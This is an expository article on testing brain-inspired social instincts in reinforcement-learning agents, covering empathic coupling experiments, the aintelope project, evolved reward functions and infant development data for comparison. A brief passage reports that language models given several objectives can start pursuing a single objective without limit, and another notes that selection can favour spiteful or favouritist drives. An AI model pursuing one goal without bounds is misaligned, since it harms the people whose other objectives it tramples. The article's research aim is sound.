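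Coupling gave both groups a motive to help, but only the full agents could see when the Partner needed food. They passed it mostly when the Partner was Low, while affective agents, which could not see this, passed it very often. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests how much seeing the Partner matters. With w = 0.5, the one-step rule is to pass only when the Partner is Low and the Possessor is High, and an agent that follows it passes about once in eleven steps. An agent that cannot see the Partner has to feed it on a schedule, and the best fixed schedule is to alternate between eating and passing, which means passing every other step.

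### Carrying food across a room

The second world is a row of five squares, with food at the right end and the Partner confined to the left end. To help, the Possessor has to pick up food, carry it four squares and hand it over. Energy now varies continuously, falling by 0.003 a step and rising by 0.1 with each meal, and the episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. A round trip takes ten steps and delivers 0.1, more than the 0.06 that the two agents together use in that time.

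In the third world, both agents move freely in a two-dimensional field and either can feed the other. An agent whose energy drops below −0.7 cannot move, so only its companion can save it. While both agents can move, each also has a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that drops its energy straight to −0.7. In one recorded sequence from the affective condition, a red agent fetches a pellet for an immobile blue one, which then moves again.

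The pattern from the first world held in the other two. Agents in the "none" and "cognitive" conditions did not learn to help, even in the field, where a rescued companion might later have helped them in return. Affective agents in the row of squares also fed the Partner at many different energy levels, so its drive varied widely.

Training took 25,000 steps in the first world, a million in the second and 20 million in the third. All three worlds are tiny compared with a child's surroundings. Researchers building homeostatic agents have begun to use larger worlds, such as EVAAA, a three-dimensional survival benchmark mentioned in AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*.

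### Learning to read an expression

In these trials, the simulator gave the Possessor the Partner's true energy as an input or included it directly in the reward. Yoshida and Man (2024) wrote in an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, that future research should move beyond this direct access. The 2025 version replaces it with a kind of facial expression.

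A small fixed network converts each agent's energy into five numbers, called its expression, which the other agent can observe. The network's weights are random but identical in both agents. The Possessor has access to both its own energy and its own expression, so it can train a second network, the *self-decoder*, to estimate energy from expression. It then applies the self-decoder to the Partner's expression, and the resulting estimate of the Partner's energy replaces the true value in the reward.

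Like Byrnes's concept finder, the self-decoder trains only on the agent's own data, which protects it from the erosion described in the last section. But the programmers specified which expression belonged to which agent, and they provided a signal that agents can't hide or fake. Byrnes's design has to work without the first kind of help, and real people have neither.

Yoshida and Man ran each version 20 times. In the row of squares, the average episode lasted this many steps:

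| Condition | Trained self-decoder | Untrained self-decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 342 to 356 | 295 to 368 |
| Affective | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full | 2,625 to 2,812 | 1,125 to 1,182 |

The ranges cover two ways of showing the Partner's state to the agent, as a raw expression or as a decoded energy level. A Partner that starts at the set point and never eats lasts 333 steps, so the cognitive agents were hardly helping. Results for the affective and full agents varied widely between runs, with margins of several hundred steps.

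The results in the right-hand column surprised Yoshida and Man. Coupled agents with an untrained self-decoder, which produces arbitrary readings, still kept their Partners alive for more than a thousand steps. This did not happen in the food-sharing world, and they suspect that continuous energy levels explain the difference. Perhaps feeding the Partner happened to lower the random network's output. If so, an agent can help regularly without reading its Partner correctly, and tests of a social circuit should measure the accuracy of the reading separately from the amount of help.

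### Was the result built in?

An artificial agent may help simply because its reward function already includes another agent's welfare, as Sanyal (2026) points out in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*. Yoshida and Man's design is open to this objection. Their coupled drive is a sum, so the reward is the fall in the Possessor's own drive plus half the fall in the Partner's. A learner that maximizes this reward will feed the Partner whenever doing so raises the total, and in the food-sharing world simple arithmetic shows whether it does before any training. The cognitive agents' failure is just as predictable, because their reward did not depend on what they saw of the Partner.

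The trial is still a useful test of which ingredients suffice. These agents had no norms, no punishment and no reward for the act of giving. Their reward depended only on two energy levels, yet they learned to make long trips carrying food they could have eaten. The experiment also produced results that are not obvious from the formula, such as the indiscriminate feeding and the partial success of the random decoder. But it cannot show where the coupling comes from in an animal, or that humans have anything like it.

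Sanyal rebuilt the comparison with a controller that does not learn. It plans by running possible actions through a model of its own body, which the partner's distress enters with strength λ. In a one-step task, the controller eats when λ is below about 0.91 and passes when it is above. In a corridor with food at one end and the partner at the other, a coupled agent delivers food on step 9. The partner finishes with energy 0.27 instead of 0.02, and the helper with 0.605 instead of 0.745.

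Sanyal argues that this is more than a renamed social bonus, because the partner's state changes the agent's own regulation and never appears as a separate goal. That describes the controller fairly, but someone still had to choose λ. Sanyal also accepts that at λ = 0 no information about the partner can reach the controller's score, so the failure to help is specific to this architecture and does not show that observation could never be enough in a richer one. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result in a different kind of agent, where predicting a partner was not enough but giving weight to its welfare was. The agreement adds little evidence, since each design includes the partner's welfare in one version and leaves it out of the other.

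Sanyal's more informative result is that helping in the corridor depended on how much energy bodies used. Helping began at λ = 0.25, the lowest positive strength tested, when bodies used little energy, but no strength up to 1 led to a rescue when they used more. In other tests, helping began at 0.1 in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing world and at 0.91 in Sanyal's one-step task. A strength that works in one world may have no effect in another, so a tester who finds no helping should vary energy use before concluding that the drive doesn't produce it.

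None of this settles the argument between Byrnes and Millidge about whether empathy needs its own circuit. The cognitive agents fit Byrnes's view that ordinary learning produces no lasting concern. However, the Partner's energy reached their networks through a separate input, so little pushed the networks to represent the two hungers similarly, as Millidge's proposal requires.

### The aintelope project

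The aintelope project set out to test Byrnes's ideas more directly. Three members of the effective altruism community in Hamburg started it in June 2022, in response to his call for someone to reverse-engineer human social instincts. Their announcement, *Brain-like AGI project “aintelope”*, says they had already built a toy world and a simple agent, and collected more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and other sources. They wanted to test whether a few instincts could shape complex behaviour in one agent and speed up its learning, and then whether a few could produce prosocial behaviour in a group. Ideally, the agents would act as if they valued altruism or honesty.

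The announcement does not include the list of instincts. The team also kept its code private, citing "potential impact", and later wrote a policy on information hazards (knowledge that could do harm if it spread). Volunteers did all the work until September 2023, when two members received funding from the Foresight Institute. In February 2024, *aintelope project update* described a simulated savanna, work on agents with several instincts, and experiments on faster learning and alignment, but gave no results.

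The team started with its own experiments but later preferred to build a platform on which other researchers could test agents, according to its managing director in the interview *Humans of AI Safety with Gunnar Zarncke*. The main published product is a set of benchmarks that team member Pihlakas (2024) presents in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*. They test whether agents can keep food and water within safe limits, avoid injury, leave enough food to regrow, and share. None of these documents reports a trial of the social instincts on the original list.

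In the sharing benchmark, two agents live on a five-by-five grid with one food tile, and only one agent can eat at a time. An agent earns a cooperation point whenever the other eats. The points reward sharing directly, so the benchmark measures whether a learner can find a cooperative policy, but not which instinct might lead to one.

Standard algorithms did about as badly as random movement. After about a million training steps in worlds whose layout kept changing, they averaged between −82 and −90 on sharing, compared with −87 for an agent that moved at random and 41.5 for one that followed handwritten rules. On the simpler task of keeping a single food level within limits, they scored about −91 or −92, compared with −91 for random movement and 8 for handwritten rules. When the layout never changed, the best learners scored close to zero on sharing.

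One of the algorithms that failed was PPO, which had managed two energy levels for Yoshida and Man. The results may differ partly because Yoshida and Man's reward responds to every step towards the set point, whereas Pihlakas's penalises the food level only once it is outside the safe range. A social circuit would fail in an agent that cannot feed itself, however good the circuit was, so a test should first check that the agent can meet its own needs.

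Pihlakas also saw cases where one algorithm did well in 95 per cent of trials and failed badly in the other 5 per cent. A researcher who ran ten trials could easily miss those failures. Pihlakas has since applied the same principles to language models, and found that when a task has several objectives, the models can start pursuing a single objective without limit.

### Other social rewards

Researchers have tried several other social rewards, mostly to make groups of agents cooperate. They did not claim that these rewards copy a human instinct. Two influential examples date from 2018.

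Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, subtracted one penalty from an agent's reward when others were doing better than it and another when others were doing worse. They describe these as simplified models of envy and guilt. Their strongest settings were 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt. In a group of three, an agent whose recent reward is 2, when the other two have 4 and 1, would lose 5 × 2 / 2 = 5 for envy and 0.05 × 1 / 2 = 0.025 for guilt. Every agent could see a running total of everyone else's recent rewards, which is again information real people do not have.

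Researchers tested groups of five agents in two games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Guilt helped in this game if enough of the group felt it. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly as agents pick more of them, and an area stripped bare never recovers. Envy worked better there, and one envious agent in five was enough because it fined those who took too much. A group can therefore do well because of an unkind drive such as envy, so a high collective score is poor evidence of compassion.

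Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing what others do. The reward measures how far an agent's action shifts the probabilities of another agent's actions from their average across all the actions the first agent could have taken. Suppose the second agent can go left or right, and goes left with probability 0.8 after the first agent's move but 0.5 on average. The influence reward is then 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. If the move made no difference, the reward would be zero.

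In both games, agents with this reward collected more apples as a group than ordinary learners. In one Cleanup run, an agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so others could infer from its movements that there were apples out of their sight. But the reward formula has no term for anyone's welfare, and a bully also changes what others do. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence need not be cooperative.

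Some current work uses *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect its own future. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) extend it to groups. An egoistic agent increases its own empowerment, and an altruistic one increases the empowerment of another agent assigned to it. The agents calculate their moves from a model of the physics and do not learn.

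In one experiment, an elastic tendon joins the tips of two motorized pendulums. Each acts to keep control of its own angle. When both are egoistic and have similar strength, they can reach the upright position together. When one is much stronger, it tends to stand upright and hold the other down. If the right-hand pendulum becomes altruistic, the left-hand one can stand up over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could not stand up alone.

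An agent may not always need an explicitly altruistic goal to help another. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes an agent that gave up some of its own freedom of action to make a "pet" more mobile, although its objective did not include helping. The agent did this when its representation of its situation included the pet's states. The pet's movements then added to the variety of states open to the agent, which is another way of making a companion's condition count as one's own.

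The egoistic pendulums have the same drive whether they cooperate or dominate, and only their relative strength differs. Byrnes's worry about the balance of power applies here too. Most small trials avoid the problem by using evenly matched agents or a helpless partner. A test meant to inform AGI design would also need to make the agent with the drive much stronger than its companions.

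## Searching for drives by simulated evolution

In all these trials, someone had to choose the social reward. Hughes and colleagues, for example, found their settings for envy and guilt by trying a grid of values. A program can automate this choice with two nested loops. In the inner loop, untrained agents spend a lifetime learning under one reward function. The outer loop compares the lifetimes produced by different reward functions, keeps the most successful functions, varies them and starts again with new agents. Natural selection shaped the innate drives of animals in a similar way.

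### The optimal reward

The outer loop needs a measure of success that is separate from the reward, because an agent rewarded for standing still could earn a perfect score and starve. This measure is called *fitness*. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the optimal reward function as the one whose learners achieve the highest fitness, averaged over a range of worlds:

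r* = argmax over r in R of E[F(h)], with W ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), W⟩

R is the set of candidate reward functions, and A(r) is the learner A with reward function r. W is a world drawn from a distribution P. The learner's life in that world produces a history h, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. E is the average of F(h) over worlds and lives, and argmax gives the r with the highest average.

Suppose the food is in the north in half the worlds and in the south in the other half. A reward for going north might lead to 900 meals in the first kind of world and 100 in the second, an average of 500. If a reward for eating leads to 600 meals in both, its average is higher. The best reward function therefore encodes what is true in every world, and the agent learns what varies between them.

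In one of their experiments, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners change from one life to the next. Fitness rises by one for each step on which the agent is not hungry, and a meal prevents hunger for one step. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one was:

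| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This agent dislikes thirst, although only food counts toward fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one also penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked, and 0.04 worked best. Agents that were rewarded too much for not being thirsty did not eat often enough. Concern for a companion could evolve in the same way if healthy companions made it easier to find food.

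### Why the best reward is not fitness itself

One of the candidates is a reward function equal to fitness, so the optimal reward function can never do worse than fitness itself. It often does much better, because real learners have short lives and imperfect models. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated bird in three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can't see it until it reaches that end. Once the bird eats the worm, another appears in one of the other two corridors.

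The bird plans with a learned model, but the model assumes that what the bird currently observes is all there is to know. It therefore keeps predicting food where the bird found food before. The search could add a reward for novelty, equal to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. An action repeated after two steps earns 0.5, and one repeated after 100 steps earns 0.99. Over 10,000 steps, the results were:

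| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for worms got stuck and did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward made up for the faulty model by keeping the bird moving.

In another of their experiments, which resembles a childhood, an agent lives for 20,000 steps in a world with two boxes that contain food only in the second half of its life. The best reward function penalised opening a box less than doing nothing, at −0.01 instead of −0.05 per step. Agents with this reward played with the empty boxes, and were ready to eat as soon as the food arrived. For similar reasons, evolution might favour social play or a wish for approval, even if neither helps a child survive at the time.

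The advantage of such drives depends on the learner's limits. Singh and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best if it wanted only to have as many descendants as possible. An agent without that understanding benefits from wanting food and sex. A search that uses a weak learner may therefore find a sympathy drive that a better learner might not need, because the drive only makes up for the weak learner's failure to see how it depends on its companions.

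### Values that evolve in a population

David Ackley and Michael Littman had already combined learning and evolution in 1991, in a simulated world of plants, trees, walls and carnivores. Each of their agents has two small neural networks. The evaluation network rates the current situation, using weights that the agent inherits from its parents and keeps for life. The action network chooses moves and learns from the ratings. If a step towards a plant raises the rating from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent becomes more likely to take that step again. The evaluation network is a set of innate values. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996), Batali and Grundy argue that such values have to evolve together with the behaviour they evaluate.

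Ackley and Littman set no fitness score. Agents that found enough energy reproduced, and the others died out. Populations with both learning and evolution outlived the rest, but the original publication gave few settings and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each version. They stopped any trial that reached 2,000 steps. The populations survived for this long on average:

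| Version | Steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Adding evolution to learning improved results by only 6 per cent, and evolution without learning did worse than a random walk. The limit of 2,000 steps probably explains part of this. According to Out of Control's *Artificial Evolution*, a popular account of the original world, successful individuals in that world lived for 25,000 steps. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules. With learning alone, these agents survived for 1,149 steps, longer than the neural agents did with both learning and evolution, so a better learner made more difference than evolved values.

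Ackley also edited the evolved genes by hand. The edited creatures did better as individuals, but their populations were always smaller than those of the unedited ones. Anyone searching for social drives therefore has to specify whether success means individual performance or population size.

### Evolved altruism

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tested this in Cleanup and Harvest, the two apple games described earlier. Each agent added an innate social reward to the apples it collected. A tiny neural network with two hidden units calculated this reward from running totals of what all five players had recently earned. Evolution adjusted the network's weights, while reinforcement learning trained the agents to play. The experiment compared three arrangements:

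| Who plays together? | Whose social reward? | Whose apples count as the reward network's fitness? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | Each has its own | The individual's | No better than no social reward in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Cooperators with cooperators | Each has its own | The individual's | Very high group score |
| Random players | All five share one | The whole group's | Very high group score |

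A toy calculation (not from the paper) shows why the first arrangement fails. Suppose an agent loses 3 apples by cleaning the water, but its cleaning gives each of the five players, itself included, 2 more. The cleaner ends up with 1 apple fewer than if it had not cleaned. When players meet at random, cleaners and non-cleaners have equally helpful companions on average, so cleaners leave fewer copies. But in a group of five cleaners, each gains 5 × 2 − 3 = 7 apples, while a group with no cleaners gains nothing. Selection favours cleaning if cleaners play together or if whole groups compete.

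Without a social reward, groups of cooperators did no better than ordinary learners, which ended up with about zero apples in Cleanup. Agents with the shared reward networks did as well as agents with the handmade envy and guilt of Hughes and colleagues.

The evolved rewards also differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. Harvest produced a more complicated network with two large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because agents also had to stop others from taking too many apples.

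This is the closest published work to an evolved social instinct, but it has important differences from a simulated childhood. Successful agents passed on their learned skills as well as their rewards, so later generations did not start from scratch. Agents also knew each other's exact earnings, and Wang and colleagues suggest replacing this information with a signal more like a smile or a frown. They also point out that in humans a shared reward network could represent a cultural norm, so even a perfect match with human behaviour would not show whether the drive was inborn.

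### Learning a reward by gradient

Trying thousands of reward functions is slow. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) replaced trial and error in the outer loop with a *meta-gradient*, which estimates how a small change to the reward function would affect the agent's success over its lifetime. The calculation follows the effect through the agent's learning. Suppose raising one number in the reward function by 1 raises a weight in the agent's policy by 0.1, and raising that weight by 1 adds 3 to lifetime success. Raising that number by 1 then adds about 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to lifetime success, so the program raises it.

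The policy starts at random in every life, and only the reward function carries over. In one task, an agent had 200 attempts to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place throughout the agent's life. The learned reward encouraged the agent to explore new places until it found the goal and then to return there, whereas ordinary curiosity rewards kept it exploring. In another task, the values of two objects swapped every 250 attempts. The learned reward began to penalize the agent's preferred object a few attempts before each swap, which made it easier for the agent to switch to the other one.

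The learned rewards also worked for different agents. Zheng and colleagues reversed the controls so that left meant right and up meant down, added diagonal moves, and switched to another learning algorithm. New agents still learned from the same reward function, while policies carried over from earlier lives did badly when the controls changed. Unlike a policy, a reward function describes what to achieve rather than how to achieve it. This supports the idea of putting social instincts in the reward function, since a newborn cannot know whom it will meet or how to please them.

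However, none of these tasks involved other agents, and the reward function was a recurrent neural network that took the agent's whole life history as input. Even if such a search found a social drive that works, researchers might not be able to write it as the readable pseudocode Byrnes wants.

### Newer searches

Some recent simulations use no fixed measure of fitness. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2024) simulated creatures that eat, reproduce and die in a three-dimensional world. Each creature inherits reward weights from its mother, along with expectations about how much reward each weight will bring. It adjusts the weights based on its own experience before passing them on. The population gave up a harmful behaviour that its original rewards had encouraged and responded appropriately to new objects. These were changes in survival behaviour,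 not social drives, and animals' genes do not record a parent's experience in this way.

Evolution can also shape behaviour without a reward function. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes agents that evolved long-distance foraging this way, given rich senses and a large, stable world. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) reports that evolving a network's starting weights can speed up its later learning. If both weights and rewards evolve, kind behaviour may come from inherited habits rather than an evolved drive. A researcher looking for drives should therefore let only the reward function be inherited, as Zheng and colleagues did.

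Language models offer another way to run the outer loop. A researcher gives the model a description of the world and a goal, and it writes several reward functions as code. Agents train under each one, the model receives their scores, and it writes improved versions. Researchers have used this method mainly for practical tasks, such as teaching simulated robots to move. It can change the rules in a reward function as well as the numbers, and people can read the resulting code, unlike the weights of an evolved network.

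A language model's training data is a drawback when the question is about evolution, because it includes a great deal of psychology and possibly Byrnes's posts. If the model proposes a reward for a friend's happiness, it may be repeating a human theory, so the proposal is not independent evidence that selection would favour such a drive. The model could also propose a reward for the act of helping, which would make the test trivial. The researcher should give the model only the fitness scores and check every proposal for rules that directly reward the desired behaviour.

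### Testing a proposed circuit

A search based on Byrnes's proposal could start with the simplified formula for the circuit. The strength of the drive, k, becomes a gene that starts at zero and can mutate in either direction. Each agent also carries a dummy gene that mutates in the same way but has no effect. If k rises well above the dummy gene's range in many separate populations, selection favours the circuit in that world.

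The researcher can then vary whether agents live with relatives or strangers, whether they share food or eat alone, and how long they depend on their parents. A circuit that evolves under many conditions plausible for early humans is a better candidate than one that evolves only among identical copies. If the proposed circuit never evolves, either the proposal or the simulated past is wrong, or the learner is too unlike a human.

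The same experiment can produce alternatives to the full circuit. A second gene could control an innate liking for a companion's contented squeak, the simpler drive suggested by the rat studies. If that gene's value rises while k stays near zero, liking the squeak was enough in that simulated world, and defenders of the full circuit would need to find a situation in which it does better. Separate runs may also evolve quite different rewards that lead to the same behaviour.

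Evolving a drive in simulation shows that the design is possible and that selection can reach it from some starting point, but not that humans have it. Human evolution happened once, under conditions nobody can fully reconstruct, and it acted on learning machinery nobody has reproduced.

### The costs of selection

The amount of computation grows quickly. Singh and colleagues considered 54,000 reward functions for the world with two boxes, which is only a six-by-six grid. Testing each function for 20,000 steps in 200 sampled worlds takes 216 billion steps. A single training run in Yoshida and Man's two-dimensional field took 20 million steps, so one run for each of 54,000 candidates would take more than a trillion.

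Selection can also favour unpleasant drives, such as spite. In Wang and colleagues' games, an agent can give up 1 point to make another lose 50. If one agent in a population of five does this once, its own score falls by 1 but the average falls by 51 / 5 = 10.2, so it gains 9.2 relative to the average. In a population of 50, the average falls by only 1.02, and the gain is 0.02. If breeding depends on relative success, selection can therefore favour spite much more strongly in a small population than in a large one. In Harvest, agents with individually evolved rewards attacked each other more than agents with the best shared reward did. However, attacks can also deter greedy players, and the experiment did not test for spite.

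Favouritism is harder to notice. Selection between groups rewards kindness to members but not to outsiders, and it may reward hostility to outsiders if groups compete for the same food. Wang and colleagues' games had no rival groups, so their agents could not have shown favouritism. A researcher could test for it with the lever from the earlier experiment, by comparing how much food an evolved agent gives up to spare a member of its own group with how much it gives up to spare a stranger. Byrnes's circuit could produce such a difference through its friend-or-enemy setting, which a designer would probably want to edit before giving the drive to an AGI.

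## Choosing the human data to compare with

A drive can spread through a simulated population and still produce behaviour unlike a child's. To check for this, researchers need observations of human development to compare with the agents' behaviour. Developmental psychology has thousands of findings, but few suit this purpose. One of the most famous is that babies prefer helpful characters, but when 37 laboratories repeated the experiment together, they did not find this preference.

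### What makes a finding usable

A finding should have been replicated before it is used for comparison, because many infant studies test only 16 or 20 babies. If 65 per cent of all babies would choose one toy over another, between 8 and 14 babies in a sample of 16 would usually choose it, or 50 to 88 per cent. A programmer who tuned an agent to one such sample would mostly be fitting it to chance variation.

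The behaviour should also appear early, before teaching can explain much of it. An early behaviour may still be learned, since a six-month-old has already had thousands of face-to-face exchanges, but less prior experience could account for it. The measure has to work on an agent without language, so looking, approaching, fetching and giving things up are more suitable than interviews and parents' questionnaires.

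Most infant studies come from North America and Europe, so a finding is more useful if it also holds where people raise children differently. Differences in timing between cultures are useful too, because a researcher can change how the agents grow up and see whether their timing shifts in the same direction.

Lastly, the designer must not have used the finding to design the agent. Byrnes shaped his circuit to explain everyday reactions to eye contact and admiration, so an agent that reproduces these reactions shows only that the code works as he intended. Likewise, once a programmer has adjusted the strength of a drive until the agents match an observation, that observation can no longer be used to test the drive.

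### Eye contact and gaze following

Farroni, Csibra and colleagues reported in *Eye contact detection in humans from birth* (2002) that babies in their first five days look longer at a face looking at them than at one looking away. This preference appears earlier than almost any other behaviour, but it is a poor test of Byrnes's circuit. The circuit includes an inborn eye-contact detector, so the programmer would be writing the result in by hand.

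Gaze following, or turning to look where someone else is looking, is a better candidate. Byrnes holds that social instincts cannot respond directly to what others see, so the circuit has no rule for gaze following and an agent would have to learn it. Several models already show how that might happen. The human data are also good. *The development of gaze following in monolingual and bilingual infants* (Byers-Heinlein et al., 2021) tested 93 infants aged 6 to 9 months and 229 aged 12 to 15 months, in 11 laboratories in eight countries. Older infants followed an adult's gaze faster and more accurately, and hearing one or two languages at home made no difference. *Early Social Cognition in Three Cultural Contexts* (Callaghan et al., 2011) also found mostly similar gaze following in one-year-olds from rural Canada, Peru and India.

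A baby might follow an adult's gaze only because adults often look at interesting things, and an agent could do the same without any social drive. Gaze following is therefore a test of the agent's learning and its environment, and agents that never develop it are probably not ready for a test of sympathy.

### The still face

Edward Tronick and colleagues introduced the still-face procedure in 1978. A parent plays with a baby as usual, then stops responding and holds a blank expression, typically for about two minutes, before playing again. *The many faces of the Still-Face Paradigm* (Mesman, van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg, 2009) pooled the results of many such studies. While the face is still, babies smile less, look at the parent less and show more distress, some of which lasts after play resumes. Kisilevsky and colleagues (1998) found the effect in both Chinese and Canadian infants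 between three and six months old.

An experimenter can freeze a simulated companion's face just as easily. In the simplified formula for Byrnes's circuit, reward = k × C × a × f × p, an agent with k = C = 1, a = 0.5 and f = 0.8 gets 0.16 from a friend who shows pleasure of p = 0.4. When the face freezes, p falls to 0 and the agent gets no reward where it expected 0.16, so it should register a disappointment. But an agent with an innate liking for movement or noise would be disappointed too. The experiment therefore needs a comparison, such as a toy that normally lights up when touched and then stops working. If the agent reacts the same way to the toy, its reaction to the face is not evidence of a social drive.

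The distress that outlasts the still face is harder to reproduce, because in the formula the full 0.16 returns with the friend's first smile. For the effect to last, something in the agent has to change more slowly, as f would under the friendship rule sketched earlier, f ← f + 0.1 × (v − f). Three steps with v = 0 lower f from 0.8 to 0.58, so the first smile afterwards adds only 0.12. Nobody designed that rule with the still face in mind, so the slow recovery is a fair test of it.

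### Helping and comforting

Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested whether 24 toddlers aged 18 months would help an adult with small problems, such as reaching a clothes peg he had dropped or opening a cabinet when his arms were full of magazines. In the control versions he needed no help; for example, he threw the peg down on purpose. He never praised or rewarded a child for helping. Twenty-two of the toddlers helped at least once, and in six of the ten tasks the group helped more often than in the control version. Most of the help came within ten seconds, before he had looked at the child or mentioned the problem.

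The controls matter as much for agents, because an agent that tends to fetch things will bring back the peg in either case. Callaghan and colleagues again found mostly similar results in their three cultures.

Teaching does play some part in infants' helping. Dahl and colleagues (2017), in *Explicit scaffolding increases simple helping in younger infants*, gave half of 69 infants encouragement and praise. Among infants under 15 months, those who were encouraged helped twice as often as the others, and still helped more for several trials after the encouragement stopped. Older infants helped about equally with or without it. The tests should therefore include simulated childhoods with praise and without it. Praise is a sign of approval, so agents with Byrnes's circuit ought to respond to it, but it would be a bad sign if they responded just as strongly at every age.

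Picking up a peg takes almost no effort or sacrifice from a toddler, and it may appeal to a child who just likes joining in. Comforting and sharing are better evidence of sympathy. In *Toddlers' Prosocial Behavior* (2010), Svetlova, Nichols and Brownell compared three kinds of help in 65 children aged 18 or 30 months. Both age groups readily helped an adult complete an action. The younger children found it harder to help with a feeling, such as by bringing something warm to an adult who was cold, and they needed the adult to tell them what was wrong. Both age groups found it hardest to give up something of their own.

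This ranking suits a simulation well because it doesn't depend on how many units of food equal one teddy bear. Pulling the lever in the earlier shock experiment costs the agent food, so it corresponds to the hardest of the three tasks. An agent that doesn't pull the lever but fetches dropped objects could still resemble an 18-month-old.

Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) studied why two-year-olds help by measuring their pupils, which widen with arousal. The children's pupils widened when an adult needed help. They narrowed again when the child helped, and by about as much when someone else did. A child who mainly wanted credit should not have been satisfied when someone else helped, so the result fits sympathy better than a wish for approval, at least at that age.

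### The preference that did not replicate

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill and failed. One character then pushed it up from behind, and another pushed it down. When the babies could reach for either character, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the one that had pushed the shape up. Many psychologists took this as evidence that moral judgement begins before language.

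It would also have been an attractive target because Byrnes's social circuit could plausibly produce the preference. A baby who sympathises with the climber feels good when the helper is on screen and bad when the hinderer is, so under the friendship rule the helper becomes more of a friend.

Follow-up studies gave mixed results. Margoni and Surian (2018) combined them in a meta-analysis and found that about two in three infants chose the helpful character, with signs that unfavourable results had gone unpublished. ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run the same experiment, then repeated the hill experiment as its fourth project, with Hamlin among the researchers. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, reports that laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old and could use the data of 567.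 In the hill scene, 49.34 per cent of infants chose the helper. In a second version, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.85 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. A 2025 correction to the paper amended one of the statistics but did not change the conclusions.

If about half of the 567 infants saw the version with the climber, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points either way. For this scene and these ages, the result is consistent with a slight preference, but not with a preference shared by two in three infants.

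A rough calculation shows how the first result would have affected an agent. It assumes that the agent chooses the helper with probability 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is how much more the agent likes the helper than the hinderer, and that d is proportional to k, the strength of the drive.

| Data | Share choosing the helper | d needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Hamlin and colleagues | 26 of 28 (93%) | 2.56 |
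| Margoni and Surian | About 64% | 0.58 |
| Lucca and colleagues | 49.34% | −0.03 |

A programmer who fitted k to the 2007 study would have made sympathy more than four times as strong as the meta-analysis supports. The agents would then have matched a famous finding almost perfectly, and people might have taken the match as support for the circuit. Fitting k to the third row would give a value of about zero.

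That last fit would also be a mistake. Infants may sympathise with people they know and still not follow a short film about shapes on a hill, and the ManyBabies laboratories used video where the original study used a live show. Other scenes have given more positive results. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) describes four experiments in which infants and toddlers judged two helpers differently, depending on how well the children understood that one action can be a means to another. Infants' brain activity also differs depending on whether they see a character helped or hindered in opening a box. The preference may exist under some conditions or develop later, but no estimate of it is yet reliable enough to fit. The preference should stay off the list of targets until one of these other scenes has been replicated on the same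 scale.

### Ages, curves and cameras

Textbooks usually give milestones, the average ages at which children start to do something. Simulated time has no natural unit, so researchers have to choose how many training steps make a month. With a linear conversion, age = c + m × steps, any two milestones that occur in the right order will fit exactly, so testing the simulation against these ages requires at least three milestones.

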